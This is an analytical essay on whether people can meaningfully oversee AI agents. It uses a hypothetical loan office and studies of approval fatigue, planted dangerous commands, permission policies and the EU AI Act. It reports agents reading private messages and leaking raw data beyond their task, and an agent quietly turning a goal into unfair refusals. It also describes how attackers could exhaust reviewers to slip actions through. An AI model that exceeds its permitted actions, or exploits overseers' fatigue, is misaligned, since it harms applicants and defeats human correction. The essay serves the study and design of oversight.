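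Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude's own rate of checking in with them roughly doubles. If users were directing their attention to where it was most needed, they would interrupt far more on complex tasks. Instead, Claude often determines when they need to look. That works when Claude detects its own uncertainty, but it wouldn't have helped Carmen, because nothing suggests that the lending agent was uncertain about her.

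Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of complacency, because most of the requests are probably harmless and ought to be approved. The 39% rejection rate supports the idea of selective supervision, since people do push back when asked about something that calls for judgement.

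The same announcement describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic was announcing an automatic replacement for these requests, so it had a reason to publish unflattering figures about people. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click through fastest may reach 50 requests sooner. Even so, the test measures how many dangerous actions people let through, which the February figures leave out.

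The lender would need that kind of information about Ana to tell selective supervision from complacency. If she is being selective, she should catch most of the serious mistakes even though she misses trivial ones. The files she skims should also be safer than the ones she reads, which the lender could check by having someone redo a random sample of both. And she should be able to say in advance which files she plans to skim and why, based on a policy such as "salaried applicants with five years in the same job" rather than "whatever came in after three o'clock."

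Her checking should also respond to changes. If the lender installs a new version of the agent, or starts lending to people with an unfamiliar kind of income, a selective supervisor reads more files for a while, whereas a complacent one keeps checking at the same rate because she still trusts a record that no longer applies.

### Why the approval rate hides missed errors

The lender already knows how many drafts its officers approve, but that figure is of little use. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of the office's 200 files a day, or four, are wrong, and that officers never reject a correct draft.

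| | Officers catch 75% of errors | Officers catch 25% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts sent back | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong drafts signed | 1 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The number of bad decisions triples, but the approval rate rises by only one percentage point. In practice it could change even less, because officers sometimes reject correct drafts. If the less careful officers also rejected two correct drafts a day, their approval rate would be 98.5%, the same as the careful officers' rate.

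Over a month of 20 working days, the manager might notice that officers had sent back 20 drafts instead of 60, and would quite possibly take this as good news. Careful officers would also send back one draft a day if the agent had improved until only about 0.67% of its drafts were wrong. The same ambiguity arose when Anthropic's engineers began to intervene less often in Claude's work. The lender couldn't tell from the number of interventions whether the agent had improved or the officers had become less careful, so it would need an independent way of knowing how many drafts were wrong.

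Suppose the agent is doing so well that the lender sends the office 800 files a day. At the same error rate, 16 are wrong. Officers who catch a quarter of the errors sign 12 bad decisions a day, and even officers who catch three-quarters sign four. But two officers working eight hours each now have 1.2 minutes per file instead of 4.8, so they probably can't catch three-quarters.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. These times are only a rough guide to checking loan files, some of which would need less time. But at 10.8 minutes each, 800 files would take 18 officers a full working day.

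## How to judge whether humans have meaningful control

If the lender sent Ana and Ben 800 files a day, a person would still sign every decision, and an auditor who only counted signatures would conclude that people were in control. Critics of autonomous weapons have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade, and their tests also apply to the lending office.

### Where the phrase comes from

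Once someone launches an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" for the debate about such weapons. Key elements of such control include timely human judgement, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that other campaigners and some governments took up the phrase. It also reports that several groups argued for a ban on these weapons because such control would be hard or impossible to establish.

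Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't have substantive control. Ana's handling of routine files is uncomfortably close to the second case.

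For some years, the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular but imprecise. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant, so they couldn't derive laws or designs from it. The paper proposes a theory with two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

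### Tracking: does the system respond to the right reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and extend it to the machines through which people act. On the original account, people control an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may recognise strong reasons to help somebody lying in the street and still be unable to leave the house. His own mind keeps him indoors, but it doesn't respond to those reasons.

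A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This depends partly on what the system would do if things were different. Their example is a system that tracks whether there are children at a military target. It would detect children if they were there, wouldn't report any if they weren't, and would adjust what it did next accordingly.

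An AI system's good record isn't enough to show that humans have meaningful control over it. One image classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The lending agent may have treated Carmen in much the same way. If many applicants with gaps in their employment default, the agent could be right most of the time even if it treats every gap alike. The lender could test this with pairs of applications that differ only in the reason for the gap, such as nursing a parent in one and dismissal for theft in the other. If the decisions never differ within a pair, the agent isn't taking the reason into account, and the reason matters to Ana.

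If the application form has no space for the reason, no agent could track it, however capable. The lender therefore has to judge the whole arrangement, including the form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. The lender could likewise add a box for the reason to the form, or stop using the agent for applicants with career breaks.

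The theory requires only that the reasons be human, whether they belong to a designer, a lawmaker or a manager. So it matters what the manager wanted when asking the agent to limit bad loans. If the manager would be dismayed to learn that the agent penalises carers, it isn't tracking even the manager's reasons. If the manager wouldn't mind, the agent may be tracking those reasons, and Carmen's refusal would then be an injustice under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They argue that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is in control of the unlawful attack and culpable for it.

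*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, which are more general and longer-term. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. Ana wants this file finished by five o'clock, which is a proximal reason, and she wants applicants to get a fair hearing, which is a distal one. A clear draft delivered on time serves the first whether or not it serves the second. The lender is also much more likely to notice a missed deadline than an unfair hearing, because late files show up in the queue the same day.

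The paper also reports an argument that the system must track the reasons that count, rather than whatever moves the person in charge. By her eightieth file, Ana may be acting on a wish to go home. An agent that served this wish perfectly would do what she wanted, but it wouldn't be under meaningful control.

### Tracing: does anyone both understand the system and answer for it?

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, deploy or use the system, who:

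- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately hold its effects against them.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, no one meets both requirements.

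The lending office could easily have the same gap. The developer knows that the agent finds its own methods of limiting bad loans, and expects loan officers to catch the unfair methods. Ana knows that applicants will blame her, but she doesn't know about the career breaks.

The manager comes closest to meeting both requirements, but whether they do meet them depends on how strictly we read "in a position to understand". On a lenient reading the manager passes, because a sample of refusals might have revealed the problem, even though nobody took one. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that control may be missing if commanders don't see a system's actions as their own, and that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. On this stricter reading, a manager who regards the agent's instructions as routine admin would fail. The stricter reading is better for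 judging oversight, because under the lenient one a lender could pass by producing reports that nobody reads.

Operators have duties too. A pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, or have somebody else check. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers must make such checks possible. On her first day, Ana could have asked how she would find out why an applicant had stopped working. If nobody could tell her, whoever designed her job would be responsible.

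### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A system could pass both tests because of a well-informed manager, while the officer checking its work was no use at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set conditions for the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

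1. Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them none, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what they could do about it.
3. Self-control: they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out. Someone may lack this through lack of sleep, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
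4. Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their account, the first three conditions are what make a person morally responsible. So if the lender deprives Ana of the knowledge she needs, it can't fairly hold her morally responsible for what she misses, although she may still owe Carmen an explanation.

The problems in the lending office each attack these conditions in different places:

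| Problem | Condition it mainly attacks | Other conditions it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model outvote Ana | Causal power | Intentions, if she stops trying |
| The draft doesn't explain the career break | Epistemic access | Causal power, since she can't tell which refusal to stop |
| Ben grows complacent or tired | Self-control | Epistemic access and intentions |
| Ana no longer sees the point of the work | Fitting intentions | Self-control and epistemic access |
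| Each file gets 4.8 minutes | Epistemic access | Causal power, if there is no time to act |

Sterz and colleagues list both exhaustion and automation bias as threats to knowledge, self-control and intentions. They also note that how each factor affects each condition often depends on context and needs more empirical research, so the table is more useful for finding problems than for measuring them.

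Complacency is particularly hard to classify. Ben can open any payslip, so on a single file he seems to have self-control and not use it. But hardly anyone could stay alert through a hundred nearly identical files every day, so over a whole day he may lack it. If he lacks self-control, he isn't morally responsible for the forgeries he misses, but if he has it and no longer wants to check, he is an ineffective overseer and is responsible for them.

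Some evidence suggests that taking away a person's power also makes them feel less knowledgeable. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash. People who feel uninformed may not be, but the feeling could discourage them from looking more closely.

Since all four conditions are necessary, the lender can't make up for a missing one by strengthening another. Making the officers more conscientious wouldn't help if the agent could outvote them. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making oversight work more motivating and satisfying, though they may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest from overseeing badly.

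### Whether a partner can also be an overseer

On a difficult file, Ana works with the agent and is also supposed to oversee it. Gilbert's rule is that nobody may leave a joint commitment without the other parties' agreement. This seems to prevent Ana from doing both, because an overseer must be entitled to stop the work without anyone's agreement.

But the rule concerns Ana's permission to act, not her ability. On Gilbert's walk, Sue can turn round and go home, but Jack would then be entitled to complain. Ana would likewise still have a working stop button, but she might be less willing to press it, because people hesitate to do things they think would wrong a partner.

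Partners could also agree to the stop in advance. Two climbers might decide before setting off that either can turn the pair back at any time. If one later does, the other has already consented. A joint commitment with this clause seems compatible with oversight, though it binds the partners much less tightly than those in Gilbert's usual examples. In any case, Ana doesn't seem to owe the agent anything, so the conflict is more likely to arise between Ana and Ben if one has to oversee the other's work.

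If Bratman's account can be extended to partners with unequal authority, it avoids the conflict over permission. Ana can drop her intention without the agent's consent, and the shared intention then ends.

It leaves a different conflict, about attention. People who share an intention treat the goal as settled and bargain over the means. They can reconsider the goal if they come across a good reason to, but an overseer has to look for such reasons. After Ana has spent twenty minutes working out with the agent how to verify a builder's income, she is probably less likely to ask whether the agent should be assessing self-employed people at all. If she helped write the draft, she is also checking some of her own work.

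A human partner can keep the right and the power to stop the work, but it is much less clear that they will notice when to use them.

### The case for control through collaboration

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, think we expect too much of the people who supervise AI systems. Under supervisory control, a person sets the system's goals from time to time, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers often use a ten-level scale from 1978 to describe how work is divided between person and computer. The lending agent is at level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.

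Tsamados and colleagues draw mainly on examples from defence. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a history of attacking friendly targets, and an Army investigation found that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which operators lose skill, as Bainbridge warned, and therefore intervene badly, and the organisation responds by automating more.

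They argue that AI systems based on large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, make matters worse. These systems process information faster than people can follow, they often fail to recognise their own limits, and their behaviour varies so much that it is hard to know what an abnormal result would look like. People therefore need what they call positive control, meaning that they contribute to the work throughout instead of only correcting it when it goes wrong. Control then comes from the collaboration, which has four requirements:

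- Shared representations: people and AI systems have the same understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits. Ana and the agent would both know that the form doesn't ask about career breaks.
- Communication: each reports problems and uncertainty while the work is going on. The agent would tell Ana that it couldn't account for two years of Carmen's life.
- Commitment: each can lock in a course of action, so that the other notices any departure from it.
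- Conventions and norms: they build up expectations through repeated work, such as that an unexplained gap always means a phone call.

This might well have helped Carmen. A message about the two missing years would have given Ana information that she could not have got by reading the draft more carefully. The proposal is also more practical now than it was in 2024. Tsamados and colleagues then counted a lack of reasoning and planning among the obstacles, but current agents can plan.

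But the failures of supervision don't show that teaming works. Its proponents report that a review of 76 experiments on human–machine teams found mainly laboratory simulations and computer games, and they acknowledge a shortage of long-term and real-world data. They also suggest that an established team would be less prone to complacency. In Anthropic's test with the dangerous commands, however, testers became less likely to refuse one the longer they had worked with the agent. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, although approving requests is a much more limited relationship than the teamwork the proponents have in mind.

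Tsamados and colleagues define control as the decisions and actions by human operators that ensure a system is effective, which includes being safe, ethical and lawful. Much of the disagreement comes from this definition, which makes good teamwork a form of control. But a team could get excellent results for years even if no one in it could stop the AI system, and few people would call that oversight. Tsamados and colleagues also distinguish control over performance from control over social and legal risks, and they admit that research on teams has concentrated on performance and lacks clear measures of control over those risks. Carmen's refusal falls under social and legal risks, since an office could produce it while meeting all its targets.

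### Control shared among many people and machines

Accounts of military AI often spread agency and control even more widely. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an argument that meaningful control depends on the relation between people, technology and context, not on the technology alone. For example, an armed robot might be acceptable on an open battlefield but not in a city. The piece also argues for designing AI as a teammate, partly because acting as a failsafe is dull and time-consuming for people. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) proposes five ways of arranging such teams, since the control available varies with the setting and the competence of the people and systems in it.

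If control is spread across an organisation, a human may not need to be present at the final moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss critics of autonomous weapons who insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Roorda replies that commanders can exercise control earlier, by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can operate at a distance, but doubt that following a procedure is enough. Commanders may be ordered to consider how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate within the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately, but they would need to actually know these things, among others, and the order doesn't guarantee that they can.

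This is why the tracing condition matters more as control becomes more distributed. A developer, a manager and two officers might together know everything necessary to prevent Carmen's refusal but fail to prevent it because none of them individually knows enough to act. Storrs-Fox's view that a mixed group needs people in the right places also supports this conclusion.

### An overseer outside the team

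Sterz and colleagues give two reasons for keeping at least one overseer out of the collaboration. The first is that an overseer's roles can conflict. They imagine a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct an AI system's unfairness. These duties clash if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who look less suitable. Ana must get through her files and also find unfair refusals, and these duties clash whenever finding one takes twenty minutes.

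The other reason is independence of judgement. A judge who sees an algorithm's high risk score for a defendant becomes more aware of evidence that fits the score. Someone who has worked with the agent from the start has had no chance to form a view without it.

An outsider missed the exchanges in which Ana and the agent settled on a verdict, so they may lose track of the work as the Patriot operators did. The outsider is likely to be better at spotting a pattern across many refusals than at judging one unusual application. Ana has the opposite strengths, so the lender has good reason to want both. But the outsider needs the authority to halt the agent without the team's agreement, or the lender has only added another person whose objections have no effect.

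### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law has its own list of what overseers need. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

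- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions here. The powers to override and interrupt support causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding support epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. They also note that the list covers the system's output but doesn't mention its input. This could matter in Carmen's case, where an officer could interpret the agent's draft correctly without knowing what the form had left out.

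The wording on automation bias is fairly weak as well. Ana could know all about the bias and still have only 4.8 minutes per file. A right to reverse an output "in any particular situation" lets her help one applicant at a time, but the rule that affects all carers stays in place. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the article adds a stronger safeguard that lenders don't have to meet. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

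They do face the rest of it. According to the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, systems that judge a person's creditworthiness are high-risk because they determine access to money and to essentials such as housing, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The lending agent's job fits the draft guidelines' definition of a creditworthiness evaluation, which McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports as an assessment of somebody's ability and willingness to pay what they owe.

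Mondaq reports that, under the draft, the exception for detecting fraud applies only to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A separate program for spotting forged payslips might therefore be exempt. The lending agent would not be, because it looks for forgeries only as part of assessing applicants.

None of this binds lenders yet. The duties for this group of systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027, the date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

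### Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 covers what people must be able to do, while Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers how the company's own models should behave toward those people. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model has to accept being shut down, and it should let a job fail if it can't finish it within the rules. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should be able to stop a model at any point in a task.

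Such a code would mainly protect causal power, since a stop button is of little use if the agent works around it. It would also resemble the climbers' agreement, because one party would accept in advance that the other may call things off.

Microsoft's draft code could help Carmen only if the lender had a suitable rule, such as one against refusing applicants because of an unexplained career break. With that rule, an agent that prioritized finishing the task might find another reason to refuse her, whereas one that followed the code would leave her file unfinished, and someone would have to ask why. Without the rule, both agents would refuse her. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what the company intends, not of how its models behave.

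### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, had helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and overreliance on AI.

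Palantir denies that there is evidence against its software, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in this strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by 26 November.

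Even if a person at the end of the process, in Ana's position, made the final decision, we still wouldn't know whether anyone had meaningful control. Nor can we tell from the pace how long anyone spent on the school. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which suggests hurried review, but many people may have worked in parallel, and some may have studied their targets for weeks.

The allegations would also point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, the process failed to track whether there were children at the target, which is the example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose. That could happen without AI. If somebody gave a warning that others ignored, at least one person had the relevant knowledge but lacked the power to stop the strike, or those with the power were unwilling to use it. If people relied too much on the system, they may have had both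 the knowledge and the power but failed to use them.

To tell these apart, investigators would have to find out what the person who approved the strike could see, how old that information was, whether the warnings reached them, and what would have happened if they had refused. None of this is in the public statements.

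## How to arrange the work so that people can oversee it

The lender can decide what Ana and Ben can see and what their refusals change when it designs their jobs, rather than waiting for an investigation to find out. There is experimental evidence relevant to some of these choices, but only advice on the others.

### Who sets the goal and who can change it

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, reports general agreement among researchers that people should be in charge of teams that include AI systems. It also lists a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Ana lacked at least the last of these, because she had no idea that the agent would turn "limit bad loans" into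 a preference against career breaks.

The manager should therefore write down limits along with the goal. For example, no applicant should be refused a loan because of a career break until an officer has asked about it. Either officer should also be able to suspend the agent's verdicts on a whole class of applicants until the manager replies. Otherwise Ana could keep correcting the verdicts on carers one at a time while the rule stayed the same.

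The limits have to be firm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only the cases that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

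The groups blocked about 60%, 54% and 40% of the excessive actions, and the people who wrote their own rules did worst. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a time when the person is busy. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the results within this group.

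Firm rules can still be misapplied, though. Yan also tested an AI classifier that decides which software tools a rule covers. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. The lender will know this part of the design is failing if exceptions become routine, or if the officers' objections pile up while the agent's instructions stay the same.

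### What people review

A single action can look harmless when the work as a whole isn't, so people can miss problems even if they approve every action, which in theory gives them the most control. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the history shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

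Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
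| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from extra information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The two fuller displays also took about twice as long as the short description, and reviewers found them much more demanding. The easiest way for the lender to apply this is to put the consequence and the missing fact next to the signature line, in words such as "Refused for two years out of work. Reason unknown."

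Reviewing every action fails when people stop doing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do.

Reviewing an agent's plan takes far fewer decisions than approving each action, and people seem to take it more seriously, judging by how often Claude Code users reject plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit, add and split the steps of an agent's plan before it carried them out. One lending plan could cover hundreds of files, so a single objection to "mark down anyone with a gap in employment" would protect every applicant who had stopped work to care for someone. But the agent may not follow the plan, so somebody has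 to check its actions against the plan from time to time.

The officers could also judge the premises and leave the verdict to the lending policy. They would decide whether the income is sufficient, whether the documents are genuine and what explains any gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which an AI model split hard questions into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception, presumably because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Splitting a loan decision could also leave out a premise, such as the reason for a gap, and then nobody would judge it. If an officer accepts every premise but still thinks the verdict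 is wrong, a premise is probably missing.

This approach does keep the officer from seeing the agent's recommendation, which may be its main advantage. In *Just Following AI Orders*, people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. They showed no bias when deciding alone, but recommendations from a biased algorithm led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. The lending agent could likewise flag "two years without employment income" without recommending a decision.

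Finally, people can review samples of finished work, which is the best way to see a pattern that no single file reveals. Errors outside the sample can still harm people, so sampling suits decisions that the lender can reverse. The lender can hold an approval for a day before paying out, but a refusal may mean that somebody loses a flat that week. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly proposes that requests for permission should show whether an action can be undone. If the same error keeps turning up in the samples, nobody is acting on the findings.

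### How often to ask

Asking for more reviews can make a system less safe if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

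Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, and Turan varied the score at which the guard would send an action to a simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through because the guard allowed them without review or because the reviewer was tired.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to pass on | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard passes on everything |
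|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The experiment uses real risk scores but assumes the fatigue. As Turan acknowledges, it therefore shows what would happen if people tired in this way, not that they do. The labels are also one person's judgement. When three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

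The formula is still useful for thinking about Ana's day. Suppose her capacity is 25. If she reads 100 files in random order, she catches about 56% of the wrong drafts. If she reads only 40, she catches 94% of the wrong drafts in those 40. But if the lender picks the 40 at random, they contain only 40% of all the wrong drafts, so she catches 38% of the total. Cutting her workload to 40 files helps only if they contain more than about 59% of the wrong drafts, so the lender needs a decent way of choosing them.

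The order of the files matters too, because in this model a routine file does harm only if it comes before a bad one. If Ana reads the riskiest files first, extra routine files at the end of the day can't make her miss a bad one earlier. A lender can sort the day's files this way every morning, but a coding agent usually needs its answer straight away.

The evidence from real people is mixed. In Anthropic's test, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. In Yan's experiment, however, receiving fewer requests didn't make people more careful. Those who received 18 approved 40% of the excessive actions, while those who received eight fewer because of the AI reviewer approved 46%. But the study took only about 11 minutes on average, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

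The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreement on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents discusses approval fatigue and warns that attackers could cause it on purpose. A fraudster might do this to Ana by sending dozens of tidy applications before a forged one. The report recommends structured review, in which people make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is. It cites Singaporean guidance recommending human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. People can review other actions in batches or monitor them as they happen.

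These recommendations draw mostly on what companies and regulators already do, not on trials. One of them, from the companion report, is to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, but an agent also looks reliable when tired reviewers miss its mistakes. The lender should therefore base that decision on independently checked files.

### How to keep judgement active

Ana may become worse at reviewing files even if the ones she sees are well chosen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Like Bainbridge, they think that people lose practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which they must step in. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success, training may push the system toward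 confident plans that are easy to skim, which people scrutinize even less.

The first part of this argument is plausible, although the colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to prove that skills have faded. The last part is more speculative. In the closest test, Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the answers a scoring model preferred did not make disempowering answers much more common.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of supports:

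- Strategic friction: overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question before approving.
- Decision design: the system saves people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and groups related actions together.
- Behavioural monitoring: managers plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant.
- Training: people regularly do the task without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is flagging.
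- Workload and scheduling: people take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Role design: overseers have the right expertise and no reason to approve by default.

Friction is the best studied of these, but the results are not very encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which designers withheld information or made people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. Such measures reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed to reduce it among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

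Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the "what if" questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and in one adjusted analysis the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful, so the lender shouldn't decide which kind of friction to add by asking officers what they prefer.

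I would still have Ana record her verdict before she sees the agent's, because this takes little effort once she has fewer files and shows how often she changes her mind. If she almost always switches to the agent's verdict without giving a reason, recording hers first has become a formality.

If the lender planted errors, it would know how many there were and could estimate the share that officers catch, which it can't do from the approval rate. With one planted error a day, officers who catch 75% would find about 15 in a month of 20 working days, and officers who catch 25% would find about five.

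Some of the planted files should leave something out. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewing tools on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best tool caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every tool missed by deleting information. Carmen's draft had this kind of fault. Litvak tested software, not people, but there is little reason to expect a tired officer to be better at noticing omissions.

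Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. Officers might then learn to recognise planted files and neglect real ones. It would be a sign of this if officers caught most of the planted errors but samples still turned up many real ones.

Rotation and practice without AI have even less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both in a position paper but don't test them. Having each officer review one file a day without AI seems worth the time, because it maintains their skill and gives the lender a baseline. If officers become slower or less accurate on these files, one a day isn't enough. Rotating people too often gives them too little time to learn what a forged payslip looks like.

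### Who oversees

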